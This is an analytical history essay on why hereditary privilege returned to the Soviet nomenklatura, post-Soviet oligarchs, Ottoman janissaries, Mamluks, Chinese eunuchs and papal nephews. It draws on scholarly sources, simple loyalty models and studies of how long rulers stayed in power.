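The Russia volume of Country Studies, a Library of Congress series, reports that the Politburo's average age rose by 13 years, compared with the 16 it would have risen if nobody had joined or left. Turnover in the Central Committee was also low. The 1981 congress re-elected 231 of the 287 full members from 1976, and 25 of the other 56 had died.

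Gorlizki argues that Brezhnev had a practical reason for this policy. Khrushchev's reorganizations had failed, and it was easier to get things done through people who had worked together for years than through constant inspections and new rules. The policy also helped Brezhnev stay in power until he died in 1982. But younger officials had to wait much longer for promotion, and the party had fewer ways to remove people who were too old or corrupt to do their jobs. Remington and colleagues go further and blame the policy for the regime's stagnation and collapse. The policy's effects are hard to separate from those of the planned economy, which was already slowing down.

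### Were officials a class?

Communists believed that classes arose from private property, so they had no obvious name for a privileged group that owned no factories. Christian Rakovsky, who opposed Stalin, wrote in 1928 of a "ruling stratum". In *The Revolution Betrayed* (1936), the exiled revolutionary Leon Trotsky also refused to call officials a class, because they had no property rights in state wealth. But he thought privileges lost half their value if parents could not pass them on to their children. He therefore predicted that officials would eventually try to become owners unless workers overthrew them.

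Milovan Djilas, who had been one of Yugoslavia's communist leaders before he fell out with the others, argued in *The New Class* (1957) that officials were already a class. No individual official could sell a steelworks or leave it to his son, but officials as a group decided how to use it and who benefited. Djilas considered this a form of collective ownership. Voslensky later made a similar argument about the nomenklatura.

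Trotsky and Djilas disagree about whether control without the right to sell or bequeath counts as ownership. Trotsky's distinction between the two is more useful for studying inherited office, because a group can stay in power for decades while the families in it change, and the purges had shown how quickly they could change. Djilas gives a better account of how officials lived, but Trotsky recognized that they still lacked the right to sell or bequeath what they controlled and had reason to want it.

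Lewin objects that Djilas and Voslensky chose the term "ruling class" partly to embarrass the Soviet government with its own vocabulary. He also thinks the nomenklatura was not a uniform group under central control, because people entered official careers by too many routes. But he accepts that "ruling class" became a fair description at some point after Stalin, once the bureaucracy had escaped effective control.

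### What happened to the children

Many children of Soviet leaders did well in careers close to power. Brezhnev's son Yuri became first deputy minister of foreign trade. Anatoly Gromyko, whose father was foreign minister for 28 years, served as a diplomat and then directed the Academy of Sciences' Africa Institute. Khrushchev's son Sergei designed missiles. These careers offered status, interesting work and often foreign travel, without the risks of running a region. None of the sons of Stalin, Khrushchev or Brezhnev reached the Politburo.

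Famous families are weak evidence about the hundreds of thousands of officials below them. Matonyte reports conflicting accounts from different parts of the Soviet bloc. According to one account, Russian officials were a closed caste that passed its privileges to its children. According to another, many officials' children in Poland and Hungary chose professional careers, usually with their parents' approval, and the nomenklatura kept recruiting from lower social groups. Matonyte places the Baltic republics somewhere between the two.

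Education was probably the most common advantage. Country Studies reports that the share of secondary-school graduates who entered university in 1980 was only two-thirds of what it had been in 1960, and that more of the successful applicants came from professional families. Much of the fall must have come from the growing number of pupils who finished secondary school. Elite children usually grew up with more books and better-educated parents, but some parents also used their influence over admissions. Unlike officials in Song China, who could use the yin privilege openly, Soviet officials had to ask for this help as a favor.

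Such favors could extend to the Central Committee. In 1981 Brezhnev's son and his son-in-law, Yuri Churbanov, became candidate members. Churbanov had also risen to first deputy minister of the interior. After Brezhnev died, Churbanov lost his post, and in 1988 a court sentenced him to twelve years in prison for corruption.

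## From Soviet posts to private property, 1985 to the present

When Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985, a Soviet factory director could help his son get into a good institute but could not leave him the factory. Ten years later many directors owned the factories they had run. The change came in small steps, mostly under laws meant to revive the economy.

### Cash from the youth league

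Soviet enterprises used two kinds of money. They paid one another by transferring money between accounts at the state bank, and they drew cash mainly for wages, within strict limits. A director might have a million rubles in his factory's account but hardly any way to spend them outside the plan.

The Komsomol, the party's youth league, opened a way around this. A decree of March 1987 created youth centers for science and technology under its local committees, according to MDWiki's *Center for Scientific and Technical Creativity of the Youth*. *Biznes-elita i oligarkhi*, by the sociologist Olga Kryshtanovskaya (2002), traces Russia's business class to these centers, because the party let them sign contracts and pay workers in cash. A factory could send a center 100,000 rubles from its account for a computer program, and the center could pay the programmers in banknotes and keep a fee. If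 the program was worth only 10,000 rubles, the rest went in cash to whoever had arranged the deal.

Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a Komsomol official in Moscow, started in business with a coffee shop. Szelényi (2010) writes in *The New Grand Bourgeoisie under Post-Communism* that he set up a trading cooperative with party money in 1987 and a bank, Menatep, the next year. Some of the bank's first capital came from trading in computers and other scarce goods, according to The Moscow Times' *Bank Menatep's Rise and Fall*. Khodorkovsky says that as the business grew, a senior official told him to choose between it and a party career, and he chose the business.

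### Licenses, debts and ministries

Officials also decided who could trade abroad. Soviet prices for oil and metals were far below world prices, so anyone with an export license could buy in rubles and sell in dollars at an enormous profit. Boris Berezovsky, a mathematician with good connections, obtained a license to export Lada cars. He bought them for less than they cost to make but sold them inside Russia, to buyers who would otherwise have waited years for one.

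Berezovsky paid the factory with promissory notes. Prices in Russia rose about 26-fold during 1992. If a trader took a million rubles' worth of goods and paid after prices had risen tenfold, the payment was worth only a tenth of the goods' value, and the state enterprise bore the loss.

Some ministries turned themselves into companies. The gas ministry became Gazprom in 1989, and the minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, became its head and later Russia's prime minister. *The Breakdown of Hierarchies in the Soviet Union and China* (Solnick 1996) notes that people in Poland and Hungary called such changes "nomenklatura privatization". Chernomyrdin did not own Gazprom, but as a company it could issue shares, which it could not do as a ministry. The journalist Paul Klebnikov estimated that Gazprom sold for $250 million in 1994 and was worth $40 billion three years later.

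### How a director came to own his factory

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, a former regional party secretary who had become Russia's president the year before, announced that every citizen would receive a voucher for shares in state enterprises. He said the country needed millions of owners rather than a handful of millionaires. In *Elites in Transition* (Aervitz, 2005), businesspeople and officials in the northwestern city of Veliky Novgorod describe what happened to the local factories.

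The state first turned a factory into a company and held all its shares. The managers had to estimate the company's value, and they had an incentive to estimate low because they hoped to buy it. The workforce then chose one of three benefit packages. One let managers and workers together buy 51 percent of the voting shares at 1.7 times their July 1992 book value.

Suppose a meat plant had a book value of 100 million rubles. Control of it cost 1.7 × 51 million, or 86.7 million rubles. If prices had risen tenfold by the time the buyers paid, that sum was worth less than 9 million in July 1992 rubles.

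The workers still owned most of the shares they had bought. But a man with five shares soon found, after coming to the first shareholders' meeting, that he had no influence. Many factories had stopped paying wages, so people sold their shares cheaply. Directors urged them not to sell to outsiders, claiming that outsiders would close the plant. One director gathered about 85 percent of the shares, probably through stand-ins, and left the rest to engineers and others he needed.

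Almost all the Soviet-era directors of the city's food plants became owners, according to one interviewee. The directors of its defense electronics plants were much less keen to become owners. Those plants had employed about 50,000 people in a city of 280,000, but the state had stopped buying most of what they made. The interviews took place more than a decade after the events, and Aervitz kept the speakers anonymous, so the details are hard to check. The difference between the food and electronics plants is still convincing, because we would expect it if directors took only the plants that were worth owning.

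A director who owned 85 percent of his plant could leave it to his daughter. He also had much less to fear from the state, which could no longer take away his livelihood by dismissing him. Share ownership had raised his F in the loyalty condition.

### The auctions of 1995

In 1995 the government was badly short of money but still owned many of the most valuable companies. Under a scheme called "loans for shares", leading banks offered to lend it about $2 billion, with shares in these companies as security. The government did not repay, and the banks took over the companies through a second round of auctions.

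Menatep registered the bids for Yukos, a large oil company that it also wanted to buy. Szelényi, relying on Klebnikov, reports that a rival group offered $350 million. Menatep disqualified the rival, and a company acting for Menatep bought Yukos for $150 million. Khodorkovsky had gone from the youth league to owning an oil company in eight years.

By then, many of the winners had never held an important Soviet post. They needed friends in the new government, and several grew close to Yeltsin's daughter Tatyana.

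### A run on the state

Solnick argues in *Stealing the State* that the Soviet system fell because its own officials opportunistically seized the property they were supposed to manage. He compares this to a bank run, in which each withdrawal makes the bank look weaker to the other depositors, so the bank can fail because people expect it to.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could work. An official looks after some state property and thinks there is a chance c that Moscow will keep its power to punish. If Moscow keeps it, an honest official has a career worth 50 and a thief has nothing. If Moscow loses it, the honest official is left with nothing, because others have emptied the organization, but the thief keeps property worth 40. Honesty pays if

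50c ≥ 40(1 − c)

which means that c must be at least 4/9, or about 44 percent. Every theft that goes unpunished lowers the other officials' estimates of c. If their estimate falls from 50 to 40 percent, they all start stealing, although none of them has become greedier.

The Komsomol is Solnick's best case. In 1987 its leaders began letting local branches control their own money, starting with 56 large organizations, and by 1989 the budgets of its different levels were almost completely separate. The central leaders then put their remaining money into banks and companies to protect it. In March 1991 the Komsomol's first secretary told Solnick that no republic's branch could claim a share of these investments if it seceded. The Lithuanian and Estonian branches had already shut down or broken away.

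Solnick also studied military conscription and the system that assigned graduates to jobs. Both involve disobedience more than theft, so they are better evidence that Moscow lost control than that officials wanted to own assets. A simpler explanation for the Komsomol case is that the reforms legalized profitable activities. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether officials took assets because they had seen others go unpunished.

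The comparison with China supports Solnick's argument. China's central government also gave local officials much more freedom, but it continued to monitor them and kept its reputation for punishing them. Shortly before a party meeting in November 1993, it moved or retired many provincial leaders, including the party secretary of Jiangsu, the richest province. Gorbachev's reputation for punishing officials was much weaker because Brezhnev had promised them secure careers. Chinese officials could also profit from businesses that local governments partly owned, which gave them less reason to steal the assets outright.

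### How many of the new elite were old officials?

The best-known figures come from surveys that Kryshtanovskaya carried out in the mid-1990s. She published some of them with the political scientist Stephen White in 1996. Later researchers counted different people and defined the nomenklatura differently. *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* (Braguinsky, 2009) follows the careers of leading businesspeople of the 1990s, including the heads of state companies. *Oligarchs, Political Ties and Nomenklatura Capitalism* (Marandici, 2024) covers the richest people in all 15 successor states. *Long Soviet shadows* (Snegovaya and Petrov, 2022) examines the elite under Vladimir Putin, who succeeded Yeltsin in 2000.

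| Group | What counted as a Soviet tie | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Russian political elite, mid-1990s | Origin in the old nomenklatura | 75% |
| Russian business elite, mid-1990s | Origin in the old nomenklatura | 61% |
| 296 leading Russian businesspeople of the 1990s | Privileged nomenklatura background | 43% |
| 218 richest people in the successor states, 2012–15 | High post in the party or state | About 20% |
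| Elite under Putin | Own career or family background | About 60% |

Marandici's figure is so low partly because he left out factory directors, whom he considers managers rather than politicians, so the new owners in Novgorod would not have counted. He also covered a later period, when younger people had had time to get rich. Of the people on his list, 47 percent had been under 30 when the Soviet Union ended.

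He concludes that the idea of former officials taking over the economy does not hold for the region as a whole. He is right if the idea is that most of the very rich had been officials. But officials were still far more likely than ordinary citizens to become extremely rich, since even 20 percent is more than six times the nomenklatura's share of the Soviet population, which was at most 3 percent.

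Individual countries also differed widely from the averages. Former officials made up 64 percent of the richest people in Turkmenistan and 31 percent in Kazakhstan, but Marandici found none in Estonia, Lithuania or Belarus. He often had only about ten people for a small country, so one more or one fewer former official could change its figure by ten points. The regional pattern is more reliable. In Central Asia, officials often stayed in power after independence and then acquired property, whereas in the Baltic states they lost elections.

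Continuity was weaker at the very top. *New Top Elites for Old in Russian Politics* compares 135 leading politicians of late 1988 with 98 of 1996 and finds that hardly any moved directly from one group to the other. Most of the new leaders had held fairly senior jobs below the top level. Snegovaya and Petrov likewise find that most of the Soviet ties in Putin's elite are to the middle and lower Soviet ranks.

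Lane (1997), in *Transition under Eltsin*, objects that past membership in the nomenklatura is a poor measure of continuity, because its members held very different views. The figures can show that officials or their children kept an advantage, but not that these people acted together or wanted the same kind of country.

### Poland, Hungary and China

Officials elsewhere in the communist world had similar chances to turn power into property but did not all use them the same way. Szelényi compared the ten richest people in Central Europe, Russia and China around 2008.

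In Central Europe, successful businesspeople had more often been managers or technical experts than party leaders. Sándor Csányi, for example, became head of Hungary's state savings bank, OTP, in 1992. Many of his colleagues sold their banks to foreigners and stayed on as well-paid managers. Csányi instead listed OTP on the stock market and gave himself and other managers options to buy shares. Foreign investors bought much of the region's industry in competitive sales, which left less for insiders to buy cheaply.

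In China, most of the richest people had started small businesses and sought political protection only after the businesses had grown. Szelényi warns that this account may leave out the children of high officials, who ran state firms and may have owned more of them than the records showed.

The Russians on the list were much younger than the Central Europeans. Eight of the ten were in their forties in 2009, too young to have held major Soviet posts, but many were close to politicians who had. Szelényi describes their wealth as something like a grant from the ruler. Berezovsky fell out with Putin and fled to England, and Khodorkovsky went to prison in 2003 and lost Yukos. Like Ottoman viziers, Russia's richest men could not be sure of leaving their wealth to their children.

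Ten people per region are too few to establish much, but an earlier survey supports the distinction between running a company and owning it. According to Marandici, the survey found that 51 percent of Poland's economic elite had nomenklatura backgrounds, compared with 49 percent of Russia's and 35 percent of Hungary's. Former officials thus held about the same share of top economic positions in Poland as in Russia, although few of the Polish officials became their country's largest owners.

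### Did officials dissolve the Soviet Union in order to own it?

In *Revolution from Above* (1997), the economist David Kotz and the journalist Fred Weir argue that much of the Soviet elite abandoned socialism because capitalism would make them richer. This resembles Trotsky's prediction that officials would try to become owners. In an article summarized by *Window on Eurasia* (2021), a Russian commentator named Romanov puts more weight on inheritance. He says the elite replaced the Soviet system because that system stopped them from passing their privileges to their children.

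The strongest evidence for this view is how little officials did to save the system. In August 1991 hardliners tried to seize power and reverse Gorbachev's reforms. Braguinsky notes that a large part of the nomenklatura sided with Yeltsin, who defeated the coup. In December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the union. Two of them, Yeltsin of Russia and Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine, had been senior party officials.

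But the hardliners belonged to the nomenklatura too. Marandici also doubts that officials could foresee the collapse or knew how to run a business. Private trade looked dangerous even to people who were good at it. The future billionaire Mikhail Fridman moved to Prague for a time because he feared hardliners would take power and prosecute entrepreneurs.

Other officials hurt the Soviet state by defending the old economy. The economist Sergei Guriev, reviewing a book by the historian Chris Miller, broadly agrees with Miller that farming and industrial lobbies blocked Gorbachev's reforms until the country went bankrupt. These lobbies wanted to keep their subsidies rather than move to a market. By 1991 the union's budget was meaningless because the expected revenue did not arrive.

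Nationalism had support far beyond the elite. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and more than 90 percent of voters in Ukraine backed independence in December 1991, though most of them could not expect to acquire a factory. Ozernoy and Samsonova argue in *Political History of Russian Bureaucracy* that Russian nationalism likewise gave officials in Moscow a popular justification for taking power from the Soviet Union.

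The bank-run account fits this evidence better than the idea of a planned collapse. A depositor who withdraws his savings usually does not want the bank to fail, and an official who took over a warehouse in 1990 did not necessarily want the Soviet Union to end. Once he had the warehouse, he had little reason to fight for a government that might take it back. The prospect of ownership therefore probably made the collapse faster and easier. There is much less evidence that officials were thinking of their children in particular, since they could also enjoy the money themselves.

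### The next generation

The children of Putin's officials can inherit property, and some have also received high office. In May 2024, at the start of his fifth term, Putin promoted Dmitry Patrushev from agriculture minister to deputy prime minister. Patrushev's father, Nikolai, had headed the security service and then spent 16 years as secretary of the Security Council. That same week, Putin made Nikolai a presidential aide, a less powerful job.

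In May 2024 Boris Kovalchuk became head of the Accounts Chamber, which audits government spending. He had run Inter RAO, a large state-controlled electricity company, for more than a decade. His father, Yuri, is a banker and an old friend of Putin's. In June Pavel Fradkov, the son of a former prime minister, and Anna Tsivilyova, the daughter of one of Putin's cousins, became deputy defense ministers on the same day. Fradkov's brother Pyotr already ran Promsvyazbank, the state bank that serves the arms industry.

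These examples are all prominent people, so we cannot infer from them what share of officials' children get such jobs or what share of such jobs go to officials' children. Snegovaya and Petrov's data on family backgrounds mostly cover Soviet-era parents, and the two researchers note that people in high office often hide information about their relatives. Still, the sons of Putin's associates have clearly risen higher in government than Brezhnev's son did.

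None of these people simply took over a parent's post, and Putin appointed them all. He has also looked for recruits elsewhere. In February 2024 he announced Time of Heroes, a program to train veterans of the war in Ukraine for government work. Artyom Zhoga, a participant and former commander from Donetsk, became Putin's envoy to the Urals that October.

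## Why inheritance came back, even among eunuchs and priests

The sons of Putin's associates were reaching ministerial rank about a century after the Communist Party drew up its first lists of posts. Janissaries' sons took over most of the corps in roughly two and a half centuries, and the sons of al-Mu'tasim's Turkish generals were leading troops in less than forty years. Several general theories try to explain why this keeps happening, and they differ in what they imply about timing.

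### Inertia, instinct and bargaining

Gaetano Mosca argued in *The Ruling Class*, first published in Italian in 1896, that every ruling class tends to become hereditary in fact if not in law, a tendency he compared to inertia in physics. Officials' sons can afford a long education, and their fathers' friends can point them toward the right openings. Mosca thought competitive examinations left much of this advantage in place, because most people could not pay for the years of preparation. He also believed that any caste with a legal monopoly of power had first held that power in practice. If he is right, inheritance should start to return almost at once, without a crisis, and the law should change only after inheritance is established in practice.

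Fukuyama (2011) argues in *The Origins of Political Order* that people are biologically inclined to favor relatives, in proportion to the genes they share, and to trade favors with friends. They do both without being taught. A state needs another way to choose its staff, and war usually forces it to find one. Early Chinese rulers learned to pick generals on merit after their relatives had died fighting in chariots. Abraham Lincoln gave commands to politicians early in the American Civil War and turned to more capable men after defeats.

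The old preference for family and friends returns when the pressure eases. Fukuyama calls this "repatrimonialization" in *Francis Fukuyama on the Repatrimonialization of Our World*, an extract from a 2025 article. An impersonal state turns back into one that serves the ruler's family and friends. He expects powerful groups to entrench themselves during a long peace, then extend their hold when a financial or military crisis arrives.

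The second step is hard to reconcile with the idea that war makes rulers promote on merit. War may have done that in early China, but Ottoman wars helped bring janissaries' sons into the corps. Fukuyama concedes that war seems to have weakened states in some regions, such as Latin America, and thinks its effects depend on factors including geography, technology and religion. He is probably right, but this makes his theory less useful for predicting when inheritance will return.

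A bargaining account deals with this problem by treating inheritance as a form of pay. A ruler who is at war, in debt or in a disputed succession needs his staff more than usual, so they can ask for more. Suppose he lets an official pass his post to his son, and the official values this at V. The loyalty condition set out earlier becomes

L + V ≥ pG + (1 − p)F

The isolated servant from the earlier example has an L of 20, a G of 100 and an F of 0. He stays loyal when a revolt has a 5 percent chance of success. If a disputed succession raises the chance to 30 percent, the ruler has to offer him something worth at least another 10. A higher salary would come out of the treasury now, while a place for the servant's son costs nothing until the father retires or dies, when a different ruler may have to pay for it.

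French kings openly sold the right to pass on an office. After the crown failed to repair its finances in the crisis of 1557, it increasingly gave in to wealthy groups and sold them privileges such as the right to collect taxes. From 1604, officeholders could secure the right to pass on their posts by paying the king a yearly fee of one-sixtieth of the office's value.

If inheritance is a concession of this kind, it should expand suddenly when rulers are weak, and strong rulers should be able to take some of it back.

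### When inheritance returned

| System | What rulers cut | What came back | How long it took | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, from 622 | Claims to office by birth, gradually | Wealth could buy posts, but top offices became less hereditary | Purchase was common by 1764 | Need for revenue |
| Cairo mamluks, from 1250 | Birth families; sons' entry to the barracks | Commands for some sons; income from endowments | About a century for commands, longer for endowments | No single event |
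| Ottoman levy, from the late 14th century | Birth families; at first, marriage | Janissary places; posts through households | Nearly 200 years | War, a new reign and falling pay |
| Soviet nomenklatura, from 1923 | Any right to keep or bequeath a post | Connections for children, then property | About 65 years for property | Reforms and weaker central control |

The Ottoman case fits the bargaining account best, since Selim II opened the janissaries to outsiders and to janissaries' sons at the start of his reign and during a war. The change was well under way by the seventeenth century, which is when Fukuyama dates it. He thinks a few weak sultans gave in to the janissaries' demands. Mosca's theory also has some support, because many janissaries already had Muslim fathers well before then, though not all of those fathers can have been janissaries.

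Bargaining explains how Soviet officials gained secure careers better than it explains how they gained state property. Brezhnev promised them secure careers when he needed their help to remove Khrushchev. But many officials who later acquired state property did so because Moscow was losing its power to stop them, not because a ruler granted it in exchange for loyalty. The auctions of 1995 look more like a bargain, because the government badly needed money, though many of the winners had never held an important Soviet post.

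In Cairo the change was gradual, with no obvious moment of concession. According to Blaydes, each generation of mamluks moved more of the land that funded the army (iqta) into endowments for their children. Some did this by handing an iqta back to the army office, buying the same land as private property and then endowing it. Villages made up entirely of iqta land covered 692,027 feddans (about 1.1 million acres) in 1376, but only 65,253 feddans by 1480.

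The army lost less than this fall suggests. Of about 500 villages that had been wholly iqta in 1376, roughly two-thirds still contained some iqta land a century later, and half were divided between iqta and endowment. The divided villages tended to be large, while those that passed to endowments with no iqta left were usually smaller and farther from the Nile and the main canals. Blaydes concludes that officers could take parts of valuable estates but could not easily take whole ones. This looks like Mosca's steady pressure against rules that still had some force, although two surveys a century apart cannot rule out a few large concessions by weak sultans.

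Mamluks' sons were also less successful at inheriting their fathers' positions after 1382, because plague and late marriage left fewer of them grown up in time. A father could not hand his command to a boy of 13, however much he wanted to and however weak the sultan was. None of the three theories would have predicted this decline.

China is the hardest case for Mosca's law to explain, because over the centuries ministers' sons became far less likely to hold office. Mosca could reply that rich families still bought schooling and, eventually, posts. But if his law allows for such a steep fall in inheritance at the top, it is hard to imagine what evidence would contradict it.

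Fukuyama's theory fits China better, because emperors kept maintaining the rules. They covered candidates' names and cut back the yin privilege for centuries after the first examinations. Bargaining helps explain how they could be so strict, since a candidate had no troops and thousands of other men wanted his place. But the Qing court sold posts when it ran short of money and let Zeng Guofan recruit his neighbors when it ran short of soldiers.

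Officials always wanted to help their families, which explains why they kept trying to restore inheritance but not why they succeeded in one decade and failed in another. The ruler's need for them and his ability to punish them explain the difference better.

### Cao Teng's heirs

Childless officials are a harder test, because they had no natural heirs to leave their posts to. Blaydes borrows the anthropologist Ernest Gellner's word "gelding" for the ways rulers kept officials from founding families, whether by castration, as with eunuchs, or by rule, as with priests. Such men were common in premodern governments. *Celibate and Childless Men in Power*, a collection of studies of eunuchs and bishops, suggests that they gave dynasties other ways to reproduce an elite.

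Cao Teng was a eunuch at the Han court. In 120 the empress dowager assigned him to serve a young prince, and five years later a group of eunuchs put the prince on the throne by force as Emperor Shun. In about 129 Shun issued an edict that let each eunuch adopt one son to inherit his wealth, estates and noble title. Cao Teng adopted Cao Song, whose son was the warlord Cao Cao. In 220 Cao Cao's son ended the Han dynasty and founded the Wei, which posthumously honored Cao Teng as an emperor. He was the only Chinese eunuch to receive that honor, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cao Teng*.

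The edict looks like a reward for putting Shun on the throne, since he issued it only about four years after the eunuchs' coup. Hoeckelmann (2020), in *Power emasculated*, points to wider changes in Han society. Great estates and networks of relatives were becoming more common, and the court was placing more weight on Confucian family duties, so eunuchs may have wanted what other men of their rank had. Both explanations could be right, since the coup would explain why eunuchs were in a position to get what they wanted.

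### Eunuch families under the Tang

Hoeckelmann's evidence is much richer for the Tang dynasty, because archaeologists have found 72 tomb inscriptions for eunuchs and 21 for their wives and daughters. Only successful men could expect such a tomb, so we can learn little from the inscriptions about the thousands of other eunuchs in the palace. The inscriptions do show that many successful eunuchs had wives, heirs and useful in-laws.

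Gao Lishi, who served Emperor Xuanzong in the eighth century, is the best-known example. He was born Feng Yuanyi in the far south and took the surname of an older eunuch who adopted him. He lost touch with his birth mother as a small child. Years later, a military governor found her and sent her to the capital, where Gao looked after her and his adoptive father's widow. Gao also got his father-in-law, a clerk, appointed as a vice minister and then a prefect. One inscription names two heirs, an adopted son and a man described by a word that can be translated as either "nephew" or "like a son".

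Cyrus had chosen eunuchs because he thought they would have nobody dearer to them than the king. But many Tang eunuchs had families who were counting on them. Hoeckelmann thinks the largest number were sent to the palace by parents who hoped their son would rise in government and help them.

Emperor Dezong, who had punished an examiner for passing too many high officials' sons, also tried to limit eunuchs' families. In 791 he ruled that a eunuch could adopt only one son, who had to share his surname and be no older than nine. Emperors kept up the pressure on officials' sons in the examinations, but eunuchs regularly broke the adoption rule, probably because they had soldiers. From the early ninth century they held the two top commands of the palace army almost without interruption, and some of these posts passed from father to adopted son.

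The Yang family lasted longest among Hoeckelmann's examples. Yang Zhilian, who died in 807, was probably the adopted son of another eunuch. Two of his great-grandsons, Yang Fugong and Yang Fuguang, were among the most powerful eunuchs of the dynasty's last decades, though one was born with the surname Lin and the other Qiao. One official history credits Fugong with 600 adopted sons. That is too many to have raised as children, so most must have been clients or followers, much like the men in an Ottoman vizier's household.

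The eunuchs' power ended in 903, when the general Zhu Wen had all but about 30 of the several thousand eunuchs in and around the capital killed. Four years later he ended the dynasty. The eunuchs' adopted families had controlled offices for generations, but those offices existed only inside the emperor's palace. *Celibate, but not childless* (2017) concludes that marriage and adoption never made up for a eunuch's inability to father children in a society that cared so much about ancestors.

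### The popes' nephews

Until the eleventh century, many Catholic priests married and tried to leave their children their benefices, which were church posts that came with an income. Pope Gregory VII insisted on celibacy. Fukuyama thinks Gregory's reasons were practical, because a church whose priests were looking after their sons could not free itself from kings and local families.

Celibacy did not stop popes from appointing relatives. The encyclopedia entry *List of cardinal nephews* reports that from the fourteenth century until 1692, nearly every pope who appointed cardinals chose at least one relative, usually a nephew but sometimes a brother, a cousin or his own illegitimate son.

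A new pope was in much the same position as a new sultan in Cairo. He had often come to power late in life, and the cardinals around him owed their positions to his predecessors. He could trust his relatives at once. *Articulating Work and Family* (DeSilva, 2018) finds that popes of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries relied more and more on their relatives, both clergy and laymen, to make sure their orders were carried out. DeSilva argues that critics called this nepotism because they imagined a pope who stood apart from work and family, when he had a state to run. That explains why popes needed loyal helpers, but not why they would have been the best people to judge whether their own nephews were fit for office.

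Between 15 and 19 of these cardinals later became pope. They still had to win an election among men whom other popes had appointed, and the wait could be long. Rodrigo Borgia became Pope Alexander VI in 1492, 34 years after the death of his uncle, Pope Callixtus III.

In June 1692 Pope Innocent XII decreed that no pope could make more than one of his relatives a cardinal, and he had the cardinals swear to uphold it. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Pope Innocent XII*, he called the poor his nephews. But his decree still let each pope make one relative a cardinal.

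Castration and celibacy didn't stop men from choosing someone to favor, but they made office harder to pass on. A janissary's son could grow up expecting a place in the corps, while a eunuch's heir could take over a palace post only if he was a eunuch too, and a pope's nephew needed the votes of his uncle's rivals to succeed him. Private wealth was much easier to pass on. Cao Song could inherit the estates of the eunuch Cao Teng without becoming a eunuch himself, and he was free to have sons of his own.

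## Did such recruitment make regimes last? Statistical studies, 2013 to 2026

Inheritance came back to all four systems in some form, but a ruler could have accepted that if recruiting outsiders had kept him or his dynasty in power. Since 2013, several political scientists and economists have tried to measure what keeps rulers in power. Their studies mostly cover the tenure of individual rulers and provide much less evidence about how long regimes lasted.

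### Counting years and rulers

| System | Years it lasted | Rulers | Average years per ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamluk sultanate | 267 (1250–1517) | About 50 | A little over 5 |
| Ottoman dynasty | About 620 (to 1922) | 36 | About 17 |
| Keju | 1,283 (622–1905) | Several dynasties | Varied by dynasty |
| Soviet Union | 69 (1922–91) | 7 or 8 | 9 or 10 |

The Qing dynasty also ruled China for 267 years, from 1644 to 1911, but had only ten emperors. Cairo's slave soldiers thus matched Beijing's examination graduates in regime durability, but the sultans in Cairo reigned on average only about a fifth as long as the Qing emperors.

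Rulers' time in power varied widely around the averages. Qaytbay reigned in Cairo for 28 years, while some sultans lasted a few months. Stalin and Brezhnev led the Soviet Union for about 47 of its 69 years. The Ottoman figure also overstates the levy's contribution, because the dynasty ruled for centuries without relying on it.

The Keju lasted thirteen centuries, but it served a succession of dynasties, so its lifespan doesn't measure how long any one regime survived. The average length of reigns under it also varied. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an anonymous website that uses Yuhua Wang's list of emperors, gives 13.8 years for the Tang, 23.2 for the Northern Song, 18.2 for the Ming and 28.7 for the Qing.

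These four systems are famous partly because they lasted, so a fair count would also include regimes that recruited in similar ways but did not last. The Sui dynasty examined men whom officials had nominated, and fell after 37 years. The Mongol Yuan dynasty brought the examinations back in 1315 and lost China in 1368.

### Kings and sultans

Blaydes and Chaney wanted to explain why kings in western Europe came to reign longer than Muslim rulers. They built two datasets. For the first, they looked for the rulers of every sovereign state in a digital historical atlas, century by century, from 700 to 1400. For the second, they traced dynasties through two reference books, Clifford Bosworth's on the Muslim world and John Morby's on dynasties worldwide. An atlas and a list of dynasties divide up the past differently, so a pattern that appears in both datasets is less likely to come from one compiler's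 idea of what counts as a state.

Tenures in the two regions were similar in 700 and had clearly diverged by about 1000 to 1100. To find when the European rise began, Blaydes and Chaney tested each possible year as a point where both the average tenure and its trend could change. The year that best fitted the data was 790, during Charlemagne's reign.

A king may reign for a long time because he took the throne young, not because his rule was secure, so Blaydes and Chaney also compared how often rulers lost power through overthrow or conquest. The *Online Appendix for "The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise"* gives the difference for 1,574 rulers.

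| Century in which the ruler took power | Western European rate of deposition minus the Muslim rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 700s | +14 |
| 800s | +10 |
| 900s | −27 |
| 1000s | −14 |
| 1100s | −21 |
| 1200s | −18 |
| 1300s | −21 |
| 1400s | −35 |

European rulers were at first more likely than Muslim rulers to lose their thrones, but from the tenth century they were less likely to. The estimates for individual centuries are rough. The one for the 1400s has a margin of error of about 31 points either way, and the one for the 1000s could be compatible with no difference. But European rulers had the lower estimated risk for six centuries in a row. The larger size of Muslim states doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Blaydes and Chaney found no systematic link between a state's size and its rulers' tenure after 1000.

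Blaydes and Chaney attribute the gap to who supplied the army. European kings got their soldiers from landowners, who could refuse to supply them and used that power to win limits on the king and eventually seats in parliaments. Sultans who bought their soldiers did not need to bargain with local notables. This made a sultan more powerful than a king but, in the two scholars' view, less secure. The notables could not restrain him and had little reason to help when his own guards turned on him. Blaydes and Chaney suggest this is why the Glorious Revolution, in which Parliament replaced a king and limited his successors, happened in England and not in Egypt.

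### A model of the sultan's choice

The online appendix contains a small formal model of this argument. The country produces an output of 1 each year. An army of N soldiers controls a share γ of the land whatever the ruler does, and a revolt succeeds with probability π. If the soldiers obey, each gets γ/N. If they revolt and win, they divide everything and each gets 1/N, but if they lose they get nothing. They therefore revolt when

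π > γ

This is the loyalty condition set out earlier, with F = 0. The ruler could prevent revolt by sharing his income equally with all his soldiers. With a large army, that would leave him almost nothing, so in the model he never does it.

Suppose the output is worth 100 and a revolt has a 30 percent chance of success. Soldiers whose land yields 10 will revolt, because they can expect 30 on average from doing so, while soldiers whose land yields 40 will stay loyal. The ruler keeps everything if a revolt fails, so the poorer army leaves him with 70 on average, compared with a certain 60 from the richer army. A ruler who thinks only about this year's income will therefore prefer the poorer army, even though it gives him a 30 percent chance of losing his throne. Blaydes and Chaney use this to explain why no sultan would choose the European arrangement.

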